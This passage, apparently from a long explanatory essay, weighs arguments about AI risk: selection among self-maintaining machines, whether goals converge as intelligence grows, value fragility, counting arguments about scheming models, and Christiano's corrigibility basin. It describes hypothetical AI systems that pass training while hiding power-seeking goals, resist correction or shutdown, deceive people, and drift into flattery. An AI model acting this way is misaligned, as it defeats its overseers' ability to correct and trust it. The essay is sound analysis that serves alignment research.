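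Ellen also has an answer to this, which is probably the best part of his case. Inspectors remove the harmful variants they can detect and leave the others to spread, so inspection selects for variants that escape it. Antibiotic resistance in bacteria shows that this can happen. But to cause extinction, the undetected variants must together make the planet unliveable while still escaping detection, and changes on that scale, such as a loss of oxygen or a rise in temperature, are relatively easy to measure. Ellen considers temperature and pressure misleading examples, because machinery would also depend on countless subtler conditions. His reply would be stronger with an example of a condition that could kill everyone and that no instrument would detect in time to act.

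Petillo supports the fifth step with an analogy from physics. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the movements of its molecules average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting one another are unpredictable because any small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. He suggests that if the world is more like the three bodies, a machine can't control the effects of its actions.

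But controlling something doesn't require predicting it far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope has an unstable orbit, so a small error would eventually carry it away. Operators measure its position and fire its thrusters briefly every few weeks, which keeps it in place for as long as the fuel lasts. They correct errors while they are small and don't need to know where the telescope would have gone otherwise. Control fails when an error grows too large to correct between measurements, and whether that would happen to a self-maintaining machine depends on its design.

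Landry also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation about what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. It shows that no single procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry infers that no algorithm could check whether an AI system is aligned with humanity.

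Rice's theorem is sound, but it is about a checker that has to give a correct answer for every program. Programmers routinely prove properties of particular programs, and a cautious checker can reject any program it can't settle. Landry's side replies that a general learner isn't a particular program, since nobody knows in advance what code it will learn. The remaining dispute is whether a machine that accepts only changes it can verify would still learn enough to be useful, which Rice's theorem doesn't settle.

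Readers who discussed Petillo's summary mostly saw the fifth step as the crux, and *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* explicitly leaves aside the proof of that step. When one reader asked for a link to the proof, a defender answered that it used an unfamiliar analytical language, and that people had to understand the premises before a formal version would help them. Another reader thought the argument assumed an incompetent superintelligence. Petillo accepted that the system's competence would be insufficient, but said this was because the task is impossible for anything, which only restates the fifth step. Readers can judge the proof only by checking its reasoning, since failed proofs have met with incomprehension just as the great theorems cited by the defender did.

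### Copies without errors

Selection requires differences between copies, so one way to prevent it might be to copy perfectly. According to information theory, this is nearly possible, because a sender can make the chance of an error in a message as small as desired by adding enough redundancy.

Suppose a stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If a machine keeps three copies and uses the majority value, it gets the wrong answer only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about one in a hundred million. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, the futurist Anders Sandberg argued that unreliable processes can be combined into a far more reliable one if their error rate is below a certain threshold. He thinks something similar might happen with AI systems.

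Ellen accepts that error correction works for bits. It also works in aircraft, where the same software runs for years under conditions that engineers understand. He denies that it extends to a machine that keeps learning, where the relevant variation doesn't come from damaged copies. An error-correcting code will preserve a harmful habit that the system has learned as faithfully as it preserves everything else.

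The arithmetic partly supports him. Majority voting works so well only because the copies fail independently. If all the copies learn from the same misleading data one time in 100,000, the vote will be wrong at least that often, however many copies there are. One critic proposed dividing an AI system into a hundred parts that must all agree before it acts. This has the same weakness unless the parts learn different things. The critic anticipated this and suggested that only one part learn at a time, so that the other ninety-nine could judge its proposals by the old standard.

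That suggestion points to a design that Ellen's reply doesn't rule out. The machine could keep the part that enforces its limits fixed, copy it almost perfectly, and let the rest learn. But the rest may eventually change so much that the fixed part can no longer check it, and updating the fixed part would bring back the variation it was meant to avoid. Designers would have to choose how much new behaviour to allow for a given amount of oversight, and it is an open question whether any choice would be both useful and safe for centuries.

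### Sacred cows

People often decline to do things that would help them multiply, and whole societies can keep up such restraint for a long time. The critic in the exchange with Ellen asked why there are still cows in India, where the Hindu majority could eat them but mostly doesn't. Perhaps a civilisation of machines could likewise treat the living world as off limits and pass that attitude on.

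Ellen replied that Hinduism is roughly 4,000 years old, which is short on the scale of human evolution. He also said that cows and people are both mammals, need much the same surroundings and benefit each other, and that some people in India do slaughter or export cattle. He added that a person who eats beef stops growing at adult size, whereas a group of machines that consumed the biosphere could use it to keep expanding. Even if machines had some basis for restraint, he argued, virtually all of them would have to practise it.

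Another commenter offered an economic explanation for the custom. A family without enough land for a cow can still own one if the cow is free to graze on other people's land, so the custom works as a form of welfare. This weakens the example further, because restraint that brings an economic benefit is poor evidence that values can hold out against selection.

Ellen's point about time seems at odds with his claim that selection among machines could destroy the biosphere in under 500 years, an eighth of the 4,000 years he gives as Hinduism's age. He can defend it by counting generations instead of years. At 25 years per generation, 4,000 years is 160 human generations, while a machine that replaced itself every month would go through 6,000 generations in 500 years. But more generations also give inspectors more chances to act, if the inspectors work at machine speed.

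His demand for almost universal restraint depends on whether those who restrain themselves can stop those who don't. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* makes the strictest version of the claim, arguing that a barrier between machine life and biological life must be perfect for all time, because a single momentary pinhole would let through a machine "species" that goes on to consume the whole carbon-based ecosystem. That follows only if nothing on the other side can stop the intruder while it is small. Rabbits overran much of Australia after people released a few, but many other introduced species have died out, and people have cleared rats from whole islands. A variant that gets through a barrier, like one that was never behind it, is fatal if it grows faster than anything can remove it.

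### Selection by customers and armies

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, reached a less absolute conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some variants leave more copies than others. AI agents can meet all three. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and among armies to favour agents that take over human jobs, deceive people and gain power, because organisations that hold back will lose to those that don't.

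He is mostly concerned with whole agents that compete while people are still buying and deploying them, whereas Landry and Ellen follow the components of a system that no longer needs people. In his account, selection also gives agents undesirable traits, including selfishness, so it can produce motives as well as side effects. Arbital's example of curiosity suggests how that could happen, since natural selection turned curiosity from a useful means into something people enjoy for its own sake. If agents that gather resources are copied more often, some of their descendants might come to want resources for their own sake. Several lineages could then converge on a final goal, which doesn't follow from Bostrom's argument. Selection for intelligence as a goal would be a special case of this.

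Hendrycks doesn't consider this outcome inevitable. He proposes carefully designing agents' motivations, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. In terms of the Price equation, these measures either correct the traits that pass from one version to the next or change which traits lead to more copies.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich responded in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that selection needn't produce selfishness when intelligent people do the selecting. They compare AI development to domestication. Dogs and cattle also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders favoured docile animals, so docility spread. Companies could select AI systems for obedience in the same way, even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

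The comparison is good, but breeders get what they select for, which may differ from what they want. Breeders selected bulldogs for flat faces, and the dogs have trouble breathing as a result. A company that keeps the AI system with the best reviews may be selecting for flattery, or for mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Domestication shows that selection by people can oppose selfishness, but whether it does depends on what they reward and how well they measure it. In both papers, the direction of selection can be influenced, and neither paper needs Petillo's fifth step.

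### The estimate of under 500 years

In one discussion, a reader suspected that the proofs behind substrate-needs convergence relied on infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens. Petillo replied that the arguments he was summarising assume neither infinite time nor timescales too long to matter. Ellen puts the relevant period at decades to centuries, and reports Landry's estimate that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry says the earlier loss of human control would take perhaps two or three generations, slowly enough for people not to notice.

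Ellen offers several reasons why machines would change faster than living things did. Machines could reuse functions that people have already built, whereas the first cells had to start from nothing. Standard hardware lets code spread without moving much matter. New hardware takes days to months to make, while a person takes decades to grow up. The Earth is also further from the conditions that suit machines than from those that suit life, so he expects machines to alter it more. The first three are good reasons to expect fast selection. The last is a reason to expect a larger change, which could just as well take longer.

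Turning these reasons into a number of years requires at least the length of a generation and the size of the advantage. A variant that starts as one copy in a million and grows 2% faster than the rest takes about 700 generations to make up half the population. That is 58 years if a generation lasts a month and 700 if it lasts a year. With an advantage of 0.2% and monthly generations, it takes about 576 years. If inspectors cancel the advantage, the variant never reaches half. Nobody has measured these quantities for self-sufficient machinery, because nobody has built any. The calculation also covers only the time for a variant to become common. Making the planet uninhabitable might take it much longer, if it ever did.

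## Whether greater intelligence pulls goals in one direction

Landry and Ellen expect selection to shape what machines do to their surroundings, whatever goals the machines have. Some writers argue that final goals also converge, because a mind that grows more intelligent will come to value the means to its ends for their own sake. If they are right, a paperclip maker and a theorem prover would eventually share a final goal, as well as a need for the same resources. Gillis asks in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* whether the space of possible values has "universal attractors or flows", and thinks most of that space is still unmapped.

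### Means that become ends

The philosopher Nick Land holds the most extreme view, that Omohundro's drives of self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity are the only purposes there are. In a blog post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land writes that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". As evidence, he claims that every final goal found in nature began as a means to some other goal and then grew out of proportion.

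Arbital's example of curiosity gives Land some support. But natural selection also produced a taste for sugar, love of children and concern for status. If means become ends, there could be as many ends as there were useful means, so he needs another reason to expect one of them to absorb the rest.

Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible but doesn't accept Land's conclusion. He argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose any goal, such as the happiness of human societies. That seems right, because the origin of a value doesn't determine what happens to it later. For example, parents who learn that their love for their children evolved because it spread genes don't usually love them less.

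Land also argues from a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he would then kill people. Land changes the pill to one that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might alter his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks that anyone who refuses this pill trusts something more than intelligence, and can't defend the refusal by reasoning without relying on what they distrust. But Gandhi can reason about the gamble with the intelligence he already has, and if he thinks the pill might well make him violent, he has a good reason to refuse it.

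### What it costs to keep a goal

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the blogger lumpenspace follows Land but offers a mechanism. lumpenspace accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring kindness, but disputes the expectation that a mind which keeps rebuilding itself would stay bound to a crude goal from its training. lumpenspace expects competition to favour agents whose goals lead them to expand their intelligence and keep their options open, and concludes that the pursuit of intelligence is the only plausible attractor. This conclusion depends on premises about cost, competition and open-endedness, each of which could fail separately.

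A fixed goal is harder to keep when a mind changes how it pictures the world. At human scale, a paperclip is a piece of bent wire, but a machine that thinks in terms of some deeper physics has to keep working out which arrangements of matter count as paperclips. It must also keep caring about them after realising that it got the goal by an accident of training, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Bostrom thought an AI with a simple goal like this would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but lumpenspace asks how hard the goal would be to keep.

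One critic replied that the machine would notice where its goal came from and not care, just as people know that evolution shaped their values and still hold them. Translating a goal into a new picture of the world may also be easy. Physicists believe that a table is mostly empty space and have no trouble putting a cup on one. An agent that wants more intelligence would have to translate its goal too. Another critic pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, such as mastering different branches of mathematics. The agent has to decide which abilities count and how to weigh them, and a new picture of the world could change its answers.

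The premise about competition is that agents with this disadvantage lose to agents without it. lumpenspace grants that a paperclip maker can do science and hoard computing power "for now" without valuing either, but argues that its motives must also survive reflection and surprises. But if a patient paperclip maker does everything a capability seeker would do, and does it equally well, selection can't favour either. The paperclip maker's goal might still drift, but competition wouldn't push it toward intelligence.

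Open-endedness means that greater intelligence keeps bringing advantages. lumpenspace describes intelligence as fitness across niches, whereas a claw helps an animal in one niche. On this view, a system that only fills space with copies of itself has stopped improving, and better systems will overrun it. A commenter answered that ants do extremely well with very little intelligence. Small programs that reproduce fast and take useful mechanisms from one another might likewise outcompete clever ones. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with people to control the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

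Another objection is that thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. Cleverer species have so far found new sources of energy, but physics may limit how many there are to find. Once technology approaches that limit, the winners could be the simplest machines able to spread through space and consume what they find. Defenders of Land's view answered that a group fighting over those resources would need good strategy as well as numbers, so winning groups would include very intelligent members. That may be true, but it would lead to a mixture of simple and clever machines, and it gives no reason for all of them to want intelligence for its own sake.

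lumpenspace also offers human history as weak evidence. Apes that wanted status somehow produced category theory, rockets and people who ruin their lives over chess. These examples do suggest that goals broaden as intelligence grows. But the chess player and the rocket engineer don't want the same thing, and both still want dinner, so the examples fit divergence at least as well as convergence.

### What the orthogonality thesis was meant to rule out

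Some defenders of orthogonality thought lumpenspace was attacking a claim nobody makes. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form, as *The Obliqueness Thesis* quotes it, adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working toward the goal. One defender said that both forms are about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. Neither form implies that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition, a claim the defender called trivially false.

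This reply protects the thesis but gives up much of what people use it for. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises advocates of AI safety for moving between saying that unfriendly AI is possible and saying that it is likely. Predicting the goals of real systems requires evidence about how those systems form and change, and lumpenspace is right that the possibility of a paperclip maximiser doesn't provide it. But this doesn't imply that the goals of real systems converge.

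### Change without a common destination

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) rejects both strong orthogonality and Land's position, which she states as a "diagonality thesis" that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She objects to diagonality because the standard theories of ideal rationality do not fix an agent's utility function or its starting probabilities for untestable claims, so two ideally rational agents could still want different things. She also denies that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. In her view, some parts of a mind change as it becomes more intelligent, but they do not converge to the same result in every mind.

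One of her arguments starts from the premise that no agent in a complicated world can compute perfectly consistent choices, and that less intelligent agents tend to have less consistent preferences. Omohundro's traveller, who prefers each of three cities to the next in a circle, has to change at least one preference to stop driving between them. Becoming more rational therefore changes what the traveller wants but doesn't determine which city the traveller will settle on, so the argument supports Taylor and not Land.

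Another argument is that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. An agent with probabilities $P(w)$ for the possible worlds $w$ picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

Only the product of probability and utility affects an agent's choices. Suppose one gardener thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely and cares equally about plants in both. Another thinks a wet summer is twice as likely as a dry one but cares half as much about plants in a wet summer. They will make the same choices. Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too, though she considers this one of her weaker arguments. The example shows that an observer can't separate the gardeners' beliefs from their values by watching them, but a machine could still store beliefs and values separately and update only one.

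Her preferred model of a limited thinker is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among a growing number of programs. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the market may settle on any of many probabilities for them. These statements resemble values in that no evidence determines a single answer. Their probabilities still change over time as the market makes them consistent with its other probabilities. If values behave like this, they will shift as a mind thinks, and minds with different starting points can end up with different values.

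A designer could try to prevent such shifts by keeping the goal in a separate part of the machine. Taylor replies that simple designs of this kind tend to fail in theory once they have enough computing power. A process inside the machine that searches through vast numbers of programs may find a better-designed agent with its own goals, which then takes over. This argument is a reason to distrust the simple designs, but it doesn't show that every way of separating the goal must fail.

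Yudkowsky defends orthogonality by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake shouldn't either. Taylor largely accepts this, but points out that the example replaces a strange value with a strange belief. As people learned more, they would revise their beliefs about which aliens were honest and what the aliens would pay for. An agent that simply wants paperclips has no such beliefs to revise. But it still has to decide what counts as a paperclip, perhaps when it learns to simulate one perfectly and must decide whether the simulation counts, and two agents that began with the same goal might decide differently.

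Taylor also observes that people who think hard about values often come to treat things they once distinguished as equivalent, for instance by concluding that personal identity doesn't depend on having the same atoms. This looks more like movement in a common direction. But those people all had human brains and had mostly read the same arguments, so their agreement is weak evidence about machines with different starting points.

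How far the obliqueness thesis is from Land's view depends on the angle between intelligence and values, which nobody can measure because there is no agreed way to measure distances between goals. Taylor roughly guesses that the angle is three degrees, which would make goals converge almost completely, though she says it is unclear what question she is answering. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai suggested that her view is in practice much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Land's, as long as mature superintelligences needn't all end up with the same values.

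### Survival as the only goal

Jamie Freestone proposes a different common end, self-perpetuation. He thinks Bostrom is wrong to treat it as a means to other goals, and that it is the final goal everything else serves. His example is a glowing bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria release a signalling molecule and light up when they detect enough of it, because a high concentration means they are crowded together inside the squid. Their glow hides the squid from predators below by matching the night sky, and the squid feeds them sugar. Freestone says it would be odd to call survival a by-product of the glowing. He argues that a paperclip maximiser, likewise, had better put its own survival first, and will make paperclips only if doing so somehow helps it survive.

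Freestone concedes that "things which fail to perpetuate themselves tend to disappear" is a tautology. It also doesn't establish his conclusion, because survival can be necessary for achieving a goal without being the goal, just as a driver needs fuel to reach a destination. An agent has to exist while it makes paperclips, but it could then use up its last resources on a final batch. Even in nature, an individual's survival can give way to something else, as when salmon survive for years and then die after spawning.

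Freestone's own exceptions support the same point. Predators can eat so much of their prey that their numbers collapse, and a parasite can be so virulent that it dies out with its host. He imagines an AI system that destroys humanity and then shuts down because nobody is left to run the power stations. If that can happen, a powerful system can act without self-perpetuation as its goal, at least for long enough to matter. Freestone regards all goals as partly illusory and says that even survival isn't strictly a goal. His claim is better understood as one about which systems last, and a system can last a long time while pursuing some other goal.

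### A paperclip maker with and without a rival

These views lead to different expectations for a superintelligent paperclip maker.

| View | With rivals | Without rivals | Direction of final goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and lumpenspace | It loses to agents that seek intelligence, or becomes one | It must keep growing more intelligent or fall apart | One attractor |
| Taylor | Its goal shifts as its thinking improves | The same | Change with no common end |
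| Freestone | It makes paperclips only if that helps it last | The same, though it may destroy itself by mistake | Self-perpetuation |
| Omohundro and Bostrom | It builds up capability to make more paperclips later | The same, but it can start on the paperclips sooner | No change required |

How far the paperclip maker falls behind a rival that wants only capability depends on whether keeping its goal intact takes more resources as it grows. In a hypothetical example, each starts with 1,000 units of resources and can grow by 10% a year. The paperclip maker puts off making clips but uses some resources to keep its goal intact. If it uses one unit a year, it has 99% as much as its rival after one century and still 99% after five. If it uses 1% of everything it owns each year, it has 40% as much after one century and 1% after five.

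So lumpenspace's argument holds only if the extra work of keeping a fixed goal grows in proportion to the machine. Working out what counts as a paperclip after a revolution in physics looks more like a one-time task, since the machine can copy the answer. The work of checking that every new component still serves the goal seems more likely to grow with the machine. The rival would need similar checks to keep its components cooperating, but could skip them if its goal didn't depend on which machine became more intelligent.

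Making paperclips also takes resources. If the paperclip maker used 1% of its resources on clips every year, it would fall behind just as fast, so it has reason to wait until the competition is over. If the competition never ends, it may never make a clip, and an observer could not distinguish it from its rival. Both would pursue the same means indefinitely while their final goals stayed different. One participant in the discussion of lumpenspace's post considered a paperclip maker that improves its intelligence for most of the life of the universe and makes paperclips only near the end. The participant treated this as an edge case for Land's theory, but it is an ordinary case for Bostrom's.

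Without a rival, even the proportional loss does little harm. The paperclip maker's resources double about every 8 years instead of every 7.3, and nobody else takes the difference. lumpenspace accepts that a crude goal might need to win only once, and calls this the real crux. lumpenspace answers that a dominant machine still has to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully model, all of which demand intelligence. But a paperclip maker has every reason to develop that intelligence, because it helps it make paperclips.

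In the discussion, lumpenspace added that dominant powers such as Rome and the British Empire never escaped selection, because they either kept adapting or broke up into parts that competed again. But those empires were made up of people with their own aims from the start. A machine made of near-perfect copies might hold together much longer, unless its parts drift faster than it can correct them. Landry and Ellen's argument faces the same uncertainty. lumpenspace admits that if a machine locked in a crude goal before selection could act, the view would be much less comforting, even if it proved correct in the long run.

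## Human-aligned directions among all the others

If final goals don't all move toward one end, some directions will suit people better than others. An aligned direction is a change in an agent that keeps it, or brings it, within what humans want or can survive. Yudkowsky thinks such directions are so few that an agent won't take one unless somebody steers it precisely. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects an agent that starts close enough to alignment to help correct its own remaining errors. Landry expects any alignment between people and self-sufficient machines to decay, because the two need different physical conditions. These views can be compatible, since alignment may be hard to reach and easy to keep for a while, but still not last forever.

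### What a missing value costs

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it reliably inherits the details of human morals. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it has the feeling of having found the perfect lover without having found anyone. He claims there is more than one value whose omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would.

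Some people reply that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would have it. Yudkowsky answers that most optimisers would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. He thinks the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how people evolved.

How much value is lost when an agent omits something people care about depends on how values combine. Suppose an agent divides ten units of resources among ten things people care about. If the worth of the result is the product of the ten amounts, an even split scores 1, and an agent that gives nothing to one of the ten scores 0, however it divides the rest. If the worth is instead the sum of the square roots of the amounts, an even split among all ten scores 10 and an even split among nine scores about 9.5, a loss of about 5%. Yudkowsky's examples are closer to the product, because a joyful moment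 loses most of its worth if nothing else ever happens.

Adding a value can do much less damage than leaving one out. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once fully spelled out. Let $U$ be a complete statement of human values and $W$ some unrelated goal, and suppose an agent maximises $U + W$. If $s^*$ is the best outcome for people and $s$ is the one the agent picks, then

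$$U(s) + W(s) \geq U(s^*) + W(s^*)$$

If $W$ never varies by more than one unit, $U(s)$ is at most one unit below its best possible value. So an agent with complete human values and a mild preference for paperclips would be fairly safe.

Leaving something people value out of an agent's goal would ruin everything only if the agent also optimised hard. One reader of the essay pointed out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide even though nobody is trying to maximise it. Things people value might also survive as by-products, but nobody could rely on that if the agent found an easier way to achieve its goal.

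### A narrow cone in many dimensions

Geometry gives an idea of how rare a suitable direction could be. In $n$ dimensions, the share of all directions that lie within an angle $\theta$ of a given one is

$$\frac{\int_0^{\theta}\sin^{n-2}t\,dt}{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^{n-2}t\,dt}$$

On a flat map, the directions within 30 degrees of north make up a sixth of all directions. The share is about one in 15 in three dimensions and one in 3,500 in ten. In 100 dimensions it is less than one in $10^{30}$, because the formula for this share raises the sine of 30 degrees, which is a half, to the 98th power.

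Most of the remaining directions are nearly perpendicular to the given one, not opposed to it. In 100 dimensions, about 70% are within six degrees of a right angle to it. Directions within 30 degrees of its exact opposite are as rare as directions within 30 degrees of the given direction itself. If goals were like this, an agent with a random one would very probably be indifferent to people and would be very unlikely to hate them.

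The calculation treats every direction as equally likely, but a small, steady push toward one direction can change the result completely. For example, suppose a process in 100 dimensions takes random steps with a typical length of 10, with a push of 0.5 toward the target direction added to every step. A single step typically points about 87 degrees away from the target, so the push is hard to detect in any one step. After 1,200 steps, the total movement is within 30 degrees of the target about half the time, and after 2,000 it nearly always is.

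A push in a slightly wrong direction is just as effective as a push in the right one. If it points 40 degrees away from what people want, more steps make the process more likely to end up about 40 degrees off. So the rarity of aligned directions matters less than how reliably training pushes toward one and how accurately people have aimed that push.

### The counting argument about scheming

Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of the rarity argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as a model that tries to do well in training because it expects this to help it or other AI systems gain power later. Such a model must also understand its own situation and care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it.

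The argument compares the goals that would lead a model to score well. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing the task its designers set or getting the reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it has reason to pass the tests whether its goal is paperclips or theorems. There are therefore "more" schemers that score well, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

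Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways a model could become a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids them. He admits that this argument isn't especially principled. Both versions rely on instrumental convergence, since there would not be so many possible schemers if only a few goals gave a model reason to seek power.

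Another version of the argument considers the course of training. By the time a model understands its situation, it may have a goal that is close to the intended one but doesn't earn the highest reward. Training will then change that goal, and if goals that lead to scheming are common enough, one of them may be closer to the model's current goal than the intended goal is. But Carlsmith notes that early training has probably already brought the model close to the intended goal. Training also works through tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the reward. He doubts that a tiny change to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family could make him care about the distant future, though he doesn't rule out that training could do something similar to a model.

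### Whether training draws at random

Critics of such arguments object that developers don't pick AI systems at random. Almost all ways of assembling car parts leave out the steering wheel, but cars have steering wheels because their makers want them. Training likewise selects a small part of what is possible, so the share of bad goals among all possible goals is weak evidence about the goals in that part.

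Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope made this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parody argument about memorisation. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that get those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. Someone counting functions would expect the network to fail on new problems, but it learned to add.

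Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples but no better than chance on others. These networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training therefore did not end up at bad solutions that were nearby, which is hard to explain if it is equally likely to find any solution that fits the examples.

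Defenders of counting reply that the parody counts the wrong things. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple function than produce a complicated one, so counting settings predicts that networks will learn to add, though it might still predict bad goals. In the discussion of the post, one defender argued that "choose a goal at random" takes less information to specify than "be helpful", and that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was.

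This reply answers the parody, but the count now depends on which goals are simple for a neural network, and nobody has a good measure of that. Another participant gave the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training rounds fixed the problem. Countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new examples, but the agent learned the intended one because it was simple as well as correct. However, the agent wasn't capable of scheming, so the case is weak evidence about systems that are.

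Belrose and Pope also dispute that the machine has a separate part that could hold any goal. They see a goal as only a summary of learned behaviour, so they think we should predict the behaviour instead. That is a useful warning about present networks, and Carlsmith suspects that a model's goals won't be cleanly separated from its habits and abilities. Their argument is less convincing for a system that plans as people do. If someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there, her goal explains the purchase even if no single part of her brain holds it.

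*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses an old puzzle to show why the choice of what to count matters. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. "Random" has no definite meaning here until one specifies how the chord is chosen. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle.

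A reader answered that aligned goals would be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable way of choosing. The essay's writer replied that very few of the possible strings of DNA that would build something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection has produced plenty of clever animals with legs. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, makes a harsher comparison, to creationists who calculate that a working protein could never arise by chance. The comparison is a fair warning against ignoring selection. But legs spread because they helped the animals that had them, and friendliness to people will spread through training only if training rewards friendliness itself and not just the appearance of it.

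A defender of the older arguments reasons by analogy that nobody should expect the continents of the farthest Earth-sized planet in the galaxy to match Earth's without a specific reason, because so few of the possible maps would match. This holds even though planets don't form by drawing maps at random and the one Earth-sized planet we know well does have that map. By the same reasoning, the burden of proof is on whoever says AI systems will be safe by default.

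The analogy shows that counting possibilities can be informative even when they aren't equally likely. It works less well for AI because developers are trying to make their systems safe, whereas nobody is trying to make the planet's continents match Earth's. The defender's opponent added that we don't know the safe region is small. People can want to put a strawberry on a plate without wanting to take over the world, so an AI system might also have limited goals. The defender replied that attempts to write down such a goal for a superintelligence had repeatedly failed, and that a human with vastly more power might not keep to such a limited goal either. Counting can't settle this, because they disagree about the size of the safe region.

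Even if training doesn't select goals at random, it may not favour goals that are good for people. The critic who stressed the difference between possible goals and trained ones also predicted that rich, difficult training environments would produce self-preservation and power-seeking as final goals, because agents with those goals would perform better. If so, an AI system trained this way could be less safe than one with a random goal.

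### A basin around alignment

Christiano's optimism doesn't depend on giving an agent exactly the right goal. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find and correct mistakes in it, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain in control of it. He argues that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible, and that corrigibility therefore has a broad basin of attraction.

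An agent usually wants its successors to share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of what people want, it will pass the distortion on, and later mistakes may add to it. But a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it has only a rough idea of those preferences, it can tell that the overseer would want it to understand them more accurately. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than crossing a balance beam, because a small misstep in the ravine does little harm.

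The proof by Everitt and colleagues that a realistic agent keeps its goal doesn't rule this out. The agent can keep the goal of doing what the overseer wants while revising its estimate of what that is, just as a waiter can keep trying to bring the right dish after learning that he misheard the order.

Christiano proposes an agent that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it accept correction. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to at that moment. The agent must already care about the overseer's wishes, and it must know enough about people to predict that they want the button to work and don't want it to lie to them. He thinks this knowledge is fairly easy to learn, and easier for smarter agents.

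An agent that approximately shares people's long-term values, and accepts correction as a means to promoting them, may still resist correction. If its values differ even slightly from the overseer's, it may conclude that correction will make things worse by its own standards. So whether the agent is in the basin depends on why it cooperates, which overseers can't easily tell from its behaviour.

Roger Dearnaley extends the claim to any sufficiently capable agent that starts close enough to alignment. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, he argues that the agent must be willing to change the standard by which it ranks outcomes, must care about what humans want when changing it, and must make overall progress toward alignment without leaving the basin on the way. It must also recognize that it can't use its present standard to judge the change, because under any consistent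 standard, keeping that standard ranks above replacing it. Dearnaley thinks the agent should instead treat the choice as a research question and look for evidence about which standard is closer to what people want.

He argues that the agent has a reason to do this, because a made object gets its purpose from its maker. An AI system that finds it has the wrong goal should therefore recognise a manufacturing fault and want it repaired. A commenter objected that this confuses two meanings of "purpose", the reason someone made a thing and the aim the thing actually has. A machine could understand that its makers had intended a different goal and still not want to be repaired.

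That objection is right about agents in general, so Dearnaley's argument needs an agent that already cares about its makers' intentions. He accepts this, and places one edge of the basin where that care exactly balances the agent's interest in itself. An agent that cares more about its makers' intentions gives up its remaining selfishness as a flaw, while one that cares more about itself agrees that it is flawed but stays as it is. He thinks a language model could start out caring more about itself, because it learns from text written by people, who evolved to look after themselves.

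### What could push an agent out

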